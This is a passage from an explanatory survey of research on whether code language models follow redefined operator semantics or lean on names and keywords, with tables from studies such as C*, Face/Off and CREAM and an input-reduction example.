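Unlike comments, keywords and operators (symbols such as `+` and `<`) affect what a program does, so changing one can change the right answer. Researchers address this by redefining the language. They give the model a program and rules that state what each symbol means, and tell it to predict using only those rules. The rules can swap the meanings of familiar symbols or give familiar meanings to new symbols. When meanings are swapped, a model that relies on the usual meanings will generally give the wrong answer.

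### One program under standard and swapped rules

Take three lines, with the variables already declared:

```
x = 12;
y = (x / 3);
z = (y + 1);
```

Under ordinary rules, `y` is 4 and `z` is 5. If the rules swap `+` with `-` and `*` with `/`, the same code multiplies 12 by 3 and subtracts 1, so `z` is 35. Getting 5 again requires swapping the operators in the code too.

| Second and third lines | Rules | `y` | `z` |
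|---|---|---|---|
| `y = (x / 3); z = (y + 1);` | Standard | 4 | 5 |
| `y = (x / 3); z = (y + 1);` | Swapped | 36 | 35 |
| `y = (x * 3); z = (y - 1);` | Swapped | 4 | 5 |
| `y = (x @ 3); z = (y # 1);` | New symbols: `@` divides, `#` adds | 4 | 5 |

The two main studies of this kind change the spelling of their programs, as in the last two rows, so the right answer is the same under every set of rules.

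As with false hints, a wrong answer here can show which symbols the model read in the old way. On the third row, a model that uses the old meanings of both symbols answers 35. A model that applies only the new meaning of `*` answers 3, and one that applies only the new meaning of `-` answers 37.

### Predicting final values

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, built their test around C\*, a small C-like language with integer variables, assignments, `if`-`else`, `while`, `break`, `continue` and `halt`, but no functions or comments. They wrote its rules in two notations. Small-step semantics needs 78 rules because each covers one small step, so an addition takes one rule to evaluate the left side, one for the right side and one for the sum. The K framework, a coarser notation, needs 36 rules and handles an addition with one.

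The programs come in three sets. The researchers adapted 162 from human solutions to programming exercises and replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, which removes another possible cue. A language model translated another 165 from C++, and a fuzzer (a tool that generates random valid programs) produced the last 165. The median program lengths in the three sets are 19, 106 and 794 lines, respectively.

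The swapped condition exchanges `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and `&&` with `||`. It leaves `=`, `%`, `!` and every reserved word unchanged. Thimmaiah and colleagues call this condition KeywordSwap, but because it changes only operators, a failure on it doesn't show whether a model treats `while` as a sign of an endless loop. The new-symbol condition replaces the keywords and all the operators with letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script.

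In the main task, the model predicts the final value of every variable, and one wrong value makes the answer wrong. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the human-written programs for some of the 11 models. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Model | No rules given | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
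|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, direct | 50 | 29 | 4 | 12 | 33 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, written reasoning | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, written reasoning | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
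| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most models did far worse with swapped operators than with new symbols, although the new symbols change more of the program. The operators' usual meanings seem to interfere with the models' predictions, whereas the unfamiliar letters used as new symbols have no usual meaning.

Written reasoning helped with everything except the swap. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 29% to 75% under the standard K rules, but accuracy went from 4% to 3% under the swapped rules. That makes sense if the model traces each program carefully but uses the ordinary meanings. One of the human-written programs adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8 and should end with 18. Its loop runs while `i <= r`, which the swap rewrites as `i >= r`. With the ordinary meaning of `>=`, the loop never starts and the sum stays at 0, however careful the trace.

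Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from early 2025, lost almost no accuracy on these short programs. On the fuzzer's longer programs, its accuracy under the K rules fell from 69% to 26% with swapped operators and to 49% with new symbols. In a long program, the model has many more chances to revert to the old meaning.

The swap lowered scores much less in a second task, where the model had to list the rules needed to execute a single statement. Under the small-step rules, QwQ-32B fell from 49% to 44%, compared with a fall from 98% to 7% when predicting final values. This is probably because each rule contains the operator it governs, so a model can find the rule for `-` by looking for a minus sign, without working out what the rule does. In a third task, writing out the complete execution, only four models got any programs right, and the best score was 35%.

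### Predicting errors

Predicting a program's final values is demanding because one mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, sets a less demanding task. The model only has to predict whether a C\* program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops with an error, name the rule the program breaks.

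They took 491 of the earlier programs and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo (remainder) by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. That makes 2,946 programs, of which a sixth are sound, and random guessing scores about 17%. All the models are open ones with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are the accuracies in per cent for five settings on the human-written programs:

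| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B, written reasoning | 99 | 79 | 91 | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written reasoning | 99 | 81 | 72 | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | 90 | 75 | 32 | 87 | 78 | 45 |
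| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct | 70 | 57 | 39 | 92 | 71 | 45 |

Across all models, the median loss was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with new symbols, the reverse of the order in the first study. The two strongest settings in the table still lost more with swapped operators than with new symbols. The reversal comes mainly from models that answered directly and from the Qwen coders.

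The choice of faults also explains part of it. The swapped condition is the same as before, so it doesn't change `break`, `continue` or `%`, and it doesn't affect whether a variable exists. Of the five faults, only division by zero involves an exchanged operator. Under the swapped rules, the faulty line might be `a = (3045 * 0)`, which looks like a harmless multiplication. A model that always read `*` as multiplication would miss every one of these programs. They make up a sixth of the total, so the model would lose 16.7 points even if it got everything else right. The three settings with written reasoning in the table lost between 18 and 27 points, so this one misreading could account for most of their loss. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swapped rules, and they suspect a bias toward ordinary division.

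With new symbols, accuracy fell most for the misplaced `break` and `continue`, more than for the arithmetic faults or the undeclared variable. This is the best evidence in either study about keywords themselves. To spot a stray `continue`, the model has to recognise both the statement and the loop that should surround it, and in this condition neither has its usual name. The result shows that models find these faults more easily when the keywords are familiar. It doesn't show that they treat the keyword alone as a sign of a fault, because `continue` is legal inside a loop, and a model that flagged every use would be unlikely to reach the scores seen with standard symbols.

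A model that found the right fault but cited a neighbouring rule got no credit. In one five-line program, for example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a modulo by zero but gave rule 24 instead of rule 23. On the human-written programs, each of the three best models made between 661 and 1,028 errors in 5,832 predictions, but only 63 to 169 of those were wrong rule numbers. The most common error was labelling a faulty program as fault-free.

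### Difficulty with the rules themselves

Both studies conclude that models rely on what they learned in training. But several of the results also fit the possibility that models fail because dozens of formal rules are hard to follow, regardless of what the symbols originally meant.

Models that answered directly did worse when given the rules, even when those rules kept the usual meanings. Qwen2.5 32B predicted 50% of final states correctly with no rules and 29% with the standard K rules. Neither this 21-point drop nor the losses with new symbols can come from a conflict with old meanings, because the standard rules keep those meanings and the new symbols have none.

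The notation also mattered more than it should have. With the same programs and the same swapped operators, QwQ-32B scored 71% under the K rules and 7% under the small-step ones. Reliance on the usual meaning of `+` doesn't easily explain this 64-point gap by itself. Part of the reason may be how the rules describe arithmetic. The K rule for addition uses a separate sign, `+Int`, for the real operation, while the standard small-step rule uses a plain `+` for both the operation and the symbol in the program. The swapped small-step rule therefore says that the expression v1 − v2 turns into v3, where v3 = v1 + v2. The minus sign has its new meaning there, but the plus sign keeps its old one. A model that applied the swap to both signs would subtract, giving the same answer as if it had relied on the minus sign's usual meaning. This can't be the full explanation, since o3-mini did better with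 the small-step rules (63%) than with the K ones (41%).

Thimmaiah and colleagues checked whether the models could read the rules. They showed each model a description and five rules, or a rule and five descriptions, and asked for the match. Most models were almost always right, including with swapped rules. The weakest results, for Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, were around 80 to 90%. The wrong options were usually similar to the right one, so this was a fair test of reading. But recognising one rule is much easier than applying many of them in the right order. If a model used the new meaning of an operator correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get a program with ten such operations entirely right only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. A score of 41% therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the rules in the other 59% of programs.

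The researchers also ruled out tokenization as the cause. Tokenizers tend to split rare letters into several tokens, and the new symbols raised the median length of the human-written programs from 81 tokens to 142. When the researchers switched to symbols that take one token each, GPT-4o-mini's score fell slightly, from 8.4% to 7.0% under the small-step rules. Its scores with written reasoning in this test are well below those in the main results (18% against 38% under the K rules), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison between the two kinds of symbol still seems sound, but it covers only one model.

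The prompt clearly tells the model to "only use the rules described in the semantics I provide" and includes a worked example in which `ans` is the sum of 10 and 23. The template has a placeholder for the addition sign, so under swapped rules the example should show `a - b` equal to 33. This demonstrates the new meaning of the minus sign, but the model still has to get the meanings of the other operators from the rules.

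The gap between the two altered conditions in the first study is the best argument against the rival reading. Both require the model to follow unfamiliar rules, but only the swap conflicts with the operators' usual meanings. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 21 points with new symbols and 72 with swapped operators under the K rules. Difficulty following unfamiliar rules probably explains much of the first drop but can't easily explain the second. A cleaner comparison would give new symbols to exactly the operators that the swap exchanges and leave the rest of the language alone. It would also help to know how many wrong answers match the ordinary reading, like the 35 in the three-line program, but neither paper reports that count.

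Even if old meanings account for the whole gap, this wouldn't show that models use a shortcut. In every ordinary C program `+` means addition, so the link between the symbol and the operation isn't a spurious correlation. A model that executed each program perfectly by the ordinary rules would fail the swapped test almost completely. The test measures how flexibly a model can set aside a learned meaning, which matters in practice because languages such as C++ and Python let programmers redefine operators. Testing whether models predict from the mere presence of a symbol, without working out what the code does, requires programs written in the ordinary language.

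### Flipping and restoring conditions

In an ordinary programming language, a programmer can change an operator without changing what the program does by making a second change that cancels the first. For example, an `if` statement behaves the same after its condition is negated, say from `>` to `<=`, and its two branches are swapped.

In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) flipped conditions in this way in solutions to Python exercises. They cut off each program just after the condition, asked the model to write the rest, and ran unit tests to check whether the finished program worked. They tested StarCoder, three sizes each of Llama 2 and Code Llama, three versions of PaLM 2, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

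A model solves a problem if its completed program passes the tests. The measure is the percentage of problems that a model solved in only one version, original or flipped, out of those it solved in at least one. On 1,000 problems from programming contests, it was 14.9% for GPT-4 and between 26% and 33% for the other models. On 103 easier problems, it was 6.0% for GPT-4. Hooda and colleagues describe such values as drops in accuracy, but the measure also counts problems that a model solved only after the flip, so the net loss may be smaller.

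They also exchanged two statements whose order doesn't matter, which gives a rough idea of how often any harmless edit changes the outcome. On the contest problems, this affected 5.1% of GPT-4's results and 6.4% of StarCoder's, far below the 14.9% and 30.9% for flipped conditions. The two edits aren't perfectly comparable, because in the reordering test the model saw the first three quarters of the program.

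For StarCoder, Hooda and colleagues compared the losses with how often each operator occurs in its training data.

| Common and rare operator | Times as frequent | Loss when the rare one replaces the common one | Loss when the common one replaces the rare one |
|---|---|---|---|
| `==` and `!=` | 3.9 | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| `>` and `<=` | 3.8 | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| `<` and `>=` | 2.2 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

In all three pairs, the model did worse when the edit introduced the rarer operator, as one would expect if it partly completes familiar patterns rather than working out which branch comes next. Hooda and colleagues suggest memorisation as an explanation. The exercises are public, and a model that has seen the usual solution may continue with it even after the condition has changed. Three pairs from one model aren't enough to distinguish memorisation from a more general preference for common operators.

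Ahmed, Yu and colleagues had made nearly the same edit a year earlier, in June 2023, and reached the opposite conclusion in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*. They tested CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two small models trained to fill in blanked-out tokens. They flipped `if` statements in Java programs, blanked out the comparison operator and checked whether the model filled in the correct one. If the original had `==`, the right answer after the flip was `!=`. In a second edit, they swapped the two sides of a comparison, so that `low <= high` became `high >= low`.

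The models accurately filled in the operator both before and after the edit, and usually got both versions of the same snippet right. Giving local variables neutral names reduced performance by less than 1% to 4%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models learned something of the code's meaning beyond its surface form. They point out that the flipped program has the same tokens as the original apart from the operator, so token frequency can't be the main basis for the answer. The programs also came from data the models hadn't trained on, which makes memorisation less of a worry than with public exercises.

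The two findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Ahmed and colleagues left both branches in place, so their models only had to supply one token. They found that the code after the blank contributed more to the prediction than the code before it. Hooda and colleagues removed the code after the blank and had the model write it. Choosing an operator to fit two visible branches is much easier, and a model could do it using local cues. In one example, a function called `isEqual` compares `a` with `b` and then returns `false` in the first branch. The words "return false" straight after the comparison suggest `!=`, and a model could learn that pattern without understanding the rest of the program. So the 2023 result rules out crude frequency rules but not richer ones, and the 2024 result shows that the models often failed to apply what they had learned when they had to write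 the code that followed. Both results are about models several generations old.

### Loop keywords and termination

Models seem most likely to learn a keyword shortcut when predicting termination, as in the invented training set where most programs containing `while` never halt. In the January 2026 tests by Sultan and colleagues, both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had near-perfect scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached F1 scores of 0.98 for programs that halt and 0.96 for those that can run forever, compared with 0.91 and 0.80 for CWM and 0.90 and 0.78 for Qwen3-32B.

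Scores this high are very unlikely to come from a rule based on `while` alone. Suppose every program that can run forever (34.4% of the set) contained `while`, and a model answered "can run forever" whenever it saw the keyword. The model would match GPT-5's F1 of 0.97 for those programs only if `while` appeared in no more than about 3% of the programs that halt. The researchers don't report how common `while` is in each group, but a collection designed to test termination must contain many loops that end.

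Low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's F1 for programs that can run forever was 0.49, slightly below the 0.51 it would have got by always answering "can run forever". The score is low partly because GPT-4o answered "unknown" 26% of the time, which counts as an error. A model with such a score may have used a weak cue, analysed some programs properly and failed on others, or mostly guessed.

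A model could reach a high score by combining several cues, such as the form of the loop condition, the presence of a counter, the size of the program and its resemblance to others in the collection, which has been public for years. Each of these might occur more often with one answer than the other. Sultan and colleagues found that GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads, while its failure rate on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion was close to zero. This could mean that the model does analyze programs but fails when many things happen at once, or that it relies on cues that work well for simple loops and poorly for threads.

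Questions with more than two possible answers are more revealing. Sultan and colleagues asked again for the exact inputs on which a program runs forever, this time for 40 more programs with products and squares in their conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 76.7% of attempts, compared with 87% on the simpler programs. Most errors were near misses, in which the model overlooked a check before the loop or found only some of the inputs. These errors suggest that the model analyzed the code incompletely rather than applying a keyword rule.

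Redefining keywords could extend this test to the yes-or-no verdicts. If `while` is redefined to mean `if`, the body of every `while` statement runs at most once. A model that still answered "runs forever" because of such a statement would be relying on the keyword's usual meaning. Testing whether the word alone is enough to produce that answer would also require `while` loops that end under the ordinary rules. Neither of the C\* studies redefined a keyword in this way.

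## Function and variable names as cues

Names are easier to test than keywords, because a researcher can change every name in a function without changing the right answer. The renaming has to be consistent and avoid collisions. In the earlier function that adds up the numbers greater than 2, renaming `total` to `n` would merge it with the loop variable, and `f([1, 2, 3, 4])` would return 8 instead of 7. Renaming can also break code elsewhere, such as a call `f(nums=[1, 2])` that uses the parameter's old name.

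In Face/Off, Shen and colleagues check that a renaming is safe by comparing the syntax trees of the two versions, which must be identical apart from the names.

### One function under four sets of names

The function below computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 2.5 and the result is 1.0. These are its first two lines in each Face/Off condition. The similar names are made up, and the others come from an example by Shen and colleagues.

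| Names | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):` | `mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` |
| Similar | `def average_absolute_difference(values):` | `average = sum(values) / len(values)` |
| Neutral | `def func0(para0):` | `var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)` |
| Borrowed | `def even_odd_count(num):` | `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)` |

`sum` and `len` stay the same because they are Python built-ins. The borrowed names come from a randomly chosen donor program and replace names of the same type in order of appearance.

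GPT-3.5-turbo completed this function correctly with the original and neutral names. With the borrowed names, it discarded the mean computed on the second line, counted the even and odd numbers, and returned the difference between the two counts, which is 0 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### Results on four tasks

Shen and colleagues tested models on four tasks. Three used 600 functions from open-source projects: matching, where a model decides whether a description fits a function; search, where it ranks functions by how well they fit a description; and summarisation, where it describes a function in one sentence. The fourth task, completion, used short Python exercises. The table shows two models per task.

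| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (% correct) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Search (rank score) | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-L) | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| | CodeT5 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
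| Completion (% passing tests) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

Every model in every task did worst with borrowed names. In matching, most of the drop in performance came from models rejecting true descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of them with the original names and 39.2% with borrowed ones. The search score is the average of 100 divided by the rank of the right function, so a model that always ranked it second would score 50.

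In code completion, all four models did better with neutral names than with similar ones. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because a near-synonym may have slightly wrong associations, while a placeholder has none.

The summarisation scores are harder to interpret, because ROUGE-L measures how much wording a summary shares with a human description. Without the word "deviation", a model may write a correct summary in other words and still lose points. An extra test with GPT-3.5-turbo shows that the score depends little on the code's structure. When the researchers shuffled all the tokens in each function, the score fell from 18.8 to 15.0, the same score the model got for intact functions with neutral names.

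Function names had the most influence. Replacing only the function name gave an average summarisation score of 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable, even though the function name typically appears only once.

Names from outside the snippet also matter. Shen and colleagues first assigned each external function or variable to a neutral name, then used the neutral name in the rest of the code. This lowered matching accuracy by 2 to 4 points more than using neutral names and adding a similar block of useless code.

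### Choosing between two descriptions

A fall in accuracy can have an innocent explanation. Names often help to identify what a function is for, so even a model that weighed all the evidence sensibly would do worse without them. To see whether borrowed names also draw a model towards a particular wrong answer, Shen and colleagues showed it the code with two descriptions, the true one and the donor's, and asked it to choose. These are the percentages of correct choices:

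| Names | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Neutral | 81.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Borrowed | 52.4 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 76.1 |

Neutral names made almost no difference to three of the models, so they could choose correctly without the original names. When the same code had borrowed names, they chose the donor's description for 21 to 27% of the functions. The loss of the original names can't explain these errors, because the neutral names had removed the same information, so the errors must come from the borrowed names. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy alone, because the wrong answers match the borrowed names.

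This evidence isn't conclusive, because there are only two descriptions to choose from. Every wrong choice is the donor's description, and a model that was confused and guessed would choose it half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.4% is close to that rate. Adding a third, unrelated description would separate the two explanations, since a guessing model would choose it as often as the donor's.

The models' summaries for code with borrowed names resembled the description of the code the names came from more than they resembled a random description, which guessing wouldn't produce. They still resembled the true description most, so the names influenced the models, but the models also relied on the rest of the code.

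### When nearby code gives the answer

Names had far less influence in a test where the answer was easy to find in the code. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable, such as integer, string or list. They selected 317 variables, taken from 217 Python projects, whose types follow from nearby code. For example, if a program contains `retries = 0` and later `retries += 1`, the variable is an integer whatever its name. They also removed comments and type annotations that would reveal the answer.

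They then changed only that variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a real name that usually goes with another type, as if `retries` became `file_names`. The accuracies were:

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Replacing the original names changed scores by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with misleading names than with neutral ones, which counts against the shortcut explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo, which had chosen the donor's description almost half the time, lost only 1.5 points.

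Models that followed borrowed names in the other tasks, which required judging a whole function, mostly ignored a misleading name when a line or two of code was enough to determine the answer. Models may therefore rely on names mainly when working out the answer from the code is harder.

But the tests also differ in how many names they change. Face/Off's main tasks replace all the eligible names, including the function's, while the type test replaces one variable and leaves accurate names around it. Replacing a single local variable also had little effect on summaries. Renaming everything in the type test could separate the two explanations. The sample is also too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

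### Attempts to reduce the effect

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on the summarisation task. One included examples of renamed code with correct summaries, and the other warned the model that names might be wrong and told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Neither prompt, nor the two together, brought scores with borrowed names up to those with original names. GPT-3.5-turbo's score with borrowed names rose from 12.8 to nearly 14.1 at best, about a fifth of the way to its 18.8 with the original names.

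Fine-tuning did more for three smaller models. The researchers trained them on functions with original names, on functions with neutral names, or on an equal mix. These are the summarisation scores:

| Model | Training names | Tested with original names | Tested with borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.5 | 9.8 |
| | Neutral | 18.5 | 13.8 |
| | Mixed | 19.3 | 10.4 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.6 | 11.7 |
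| | Neutral | 20.9 | 15.0 |
| | Mixed | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Original | 22.2 | 12.3 |
| | Neutral | 20.7 | 16.0 |
| | Mixed | 21.3 | 13.2 |

Training on neutral names roughly halved the gap, partly because it lowered scores with original names by 1 to 2 points. Training on the mixed set mostly avoided this drop but narrowed the gap by only 6 to 18%.

A script could also replace all names with neutral ones before the model receives the code. In the matching task, this would raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on functions with borrowed names from 67.9% to 79.7%, but lower it on well-named functions from 88.3% to 79.7%. By these figures, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than 42% of functions had names as wrong as the borrowed ones.

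In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the benefit of names without the harm in models that suggest a name for a function. One such model correctly suggested "sort" for a sorting function, but suggested "open" after they renamed the variable `arr` to `f`. They think the model had learned a spurious correlation between `f` and "open", because programmers often use `f` for a file in functions that open one.

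Their method, CREAM, uses counterfactual inference, which here means asking what the model would predict if it had only the names. During training, the model learns to answer from the code without names, from the complete code, and from the names alone. Call the scores it gives a candidate answer Z_code, Z_all and Z_names. CREAM then picks the answer with the highest total:

Z = Z_code + Z_all + (1 − α) × Z_names

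The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the names-only score to remove. Suppose "sort" scores 2, 1 and 0, and "open" scores 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with the names-only score listed last. With α = 0, "open" has the higher total, 5 to 3. With α = 0.8, the total for "open" falls to 2.6, while "sort" stays at 3 and becomes the prediction. Names still affect the prediction through Z_all, which uses both the names and the code.

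Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on programs with randomly substituted names. CREAM raised CodeBERT's average F1 score for suggesting function names from 17.9 to 26.1 on these programs, compared with about 40 on the original programs with or without CREAM. It also raised CodeBERT's accuracy in detecting flaws in renamed code from 57.2% to 62.0%, close to the 63.5% that CodeBERT reached without CREAM on code with the original names.

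Most of this gain seems to come from training the model to answer without names rather than from the subtraction. On PHP functions, CodeBERT scored 23.4 without CREAM, 31.3 with CREAM's training alone, and 35.8 with the subtraction added. The larger gain from training agrees with Face/Off's results for training on neutral names.

### Newer models

Face/Off appeared in September 2026, but none of its models is newer than 2024. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested some later models on output prediction and told them to reason step by step. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, on 96 solutions to competitive programming problems. Lookalike names are strings of characters that are hard to tell apart.

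| Model | Original | Neutral | Lookalike | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.5 |

Lookalike names did the most harm to every model, and misleading names did much less. If the models had mainly been relying on what names mean, misleading names should have done more harm than lookalikes. The models probably mixed up the variables, as people would too.

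Names can also help a model recall a memorised answer. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model predicted the output for the old input. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike names and twice with misleading ones. DeepSeek V3 never did so on these programs. A drop in performance after renaming can therefore mean that the model no longer recalls a memorised answer, rather than that it had been reasoning from the names.

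Summaries of ordinary software depended on names much more than summaries of competition programs did. GPT-4o's score for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without the original names. It recognised one program as a Minesweeper game when it had the names, but without them it described grid updates line by line. On the competition programs, whose names are typically about two characters long, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

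In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced names with common ones from unrelated Python projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in predicting outputs barely changed, from 99.2% to 98.4%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to about 76%. This drop is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 relies heavily on names, because its accuracy fell about as much when the researchers restructured the code instead, and fell to 79.6% when they changed only the inputs. The original questions are public, so GPT-5.2 may have remembered many of the answers. The researchers also used the default settings, under which it may have done little reasoning.

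Random names can even improve some results. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that when models had to recognise algorithms, random names made them miss 4 to 5 percentage points more of the true cases but made their positive answers more reliable. With random names, a method that doesn't implement the algorithm can't cause a false match by being called `sort`. The strongest models may also correct wrong names if they can read the code easily. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in every test on readable code, but kept wrong names when reconstructing heavily scrambled code.

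### Comparison with human readers

People use names as cues too, so a fair comparison tests people and models on the same programs. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science students to predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions without running them. The misleading versions used real names from other software, with all the names in a function taken from one subject area so that they seemed to belong together. In June 2026, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* reported results for seven small open models on the same 20 functions. The table shows the three strongest, with accuracy in per cent.

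| Group or model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Least experienced students | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |

The two strongest models, both trained to reason, lost almost no accuracy with neutral names but 11 to 12 points with misleading ones. The same pattern appeared in Face/Off's choice between two descriptions. However, function names are the most influential kind, and the large drop came in the only version where the function itself did not have a neutral name.

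Students' accuracy was only 2.4 points lower overall with misleading names, but it fell from 43% to 26% in JavaScript and rose from 38% to 50% in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar names made students trace the Python code more carefully. Students did take about a minute longer on renamed code, and with misleading names their correct answers took longer than their wrong ones. But each of the four accuracy percentages is based on only about 60 answers.

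The most experienced students appeared to do better with misleading names than with the original ones, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* reports that no model reproduced this. There is little evidence that this reflects a real difference between people and models. These "experts" were undergraduates with at least a year's experience in the language, and their percentages correspond to 15 correct answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 with the original ones, a difference that could easily be chance. One weak model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, also improved with misleading names, from 9.4% to 13.4%, but it gained just as much from neutral ones.

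## Finding which tokens a prediction depends on

Every test so far changed a feature chosen in advance, such as a comment, an operator or a name, to see whether the prediction changed too. Input reduction, which doesn't require choosing a feature first, deletes parts of a program for as long as the model keeps giving the same answer. Whatever remains is enough to produce that answer. If a model still classifies a program as vulnerable after the flaw has been deleted, its prediction for the shortened program can't depend on the flaw.

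### Input reduction

The usual algorithm is delta debugging, which programmers first used to shrink long web pages that crashed the Mozilla browser. Applied to a code model, it works on the program's tokens:

1. Split the program into two parts.
2. Try each part alone. If the model's answer survives, keep only that part and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, try deleting each part in turn. If the answer survives, keep the deletion and carry on with the rest.
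4. If nothing worked, split the program into twice as many parts and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop when the parts are single tokens and no deletion works.

The result is "1-minimal", which means that no single token can be removed from it. Removing two tokens together might still work, so the result isn't always the shortest possible program. Finding the shortest one for certain could require trying every subset of the tokens.

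Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used this method on models that detect security flaws. They also required each shortened program to compile and to contain no new flaw.

Here is a small invented example in C:

```
void f() {
    char buf[10];
    int i;
    for (i = 0; i <= 10; i++)
        buf[i] = 'A';
}
```

The array has room for ten characters, at positions 0 to 9, but the loop also writes to position 10. Suppose a model has learned the shortcut "contains `for`, so vulnerable". These are some of the deletions that the algorithm might try in the function's body:

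| Deleted text | Compiles? | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | No | (not asked) | Restored |
| `buf[i] = 'A'` | Yes | Vulnerable | Deletion kept |
| `char buf[10];` | Yes | Vulnerable | Deletion kept |
| `i = 0`, `i <= 10` and `i++` | Yes | Vulnerable | Deletion kept |
| `int i;` | Yes | Vulnerable | Deletion kept |
| `for (;;)` | Yes | Not vulnerable | Restored |

The remaining code, `void f() { for (;;) ; }`, runs forever but writes to no array. The second deletion removed the overflow, but the prediction stayed the same.

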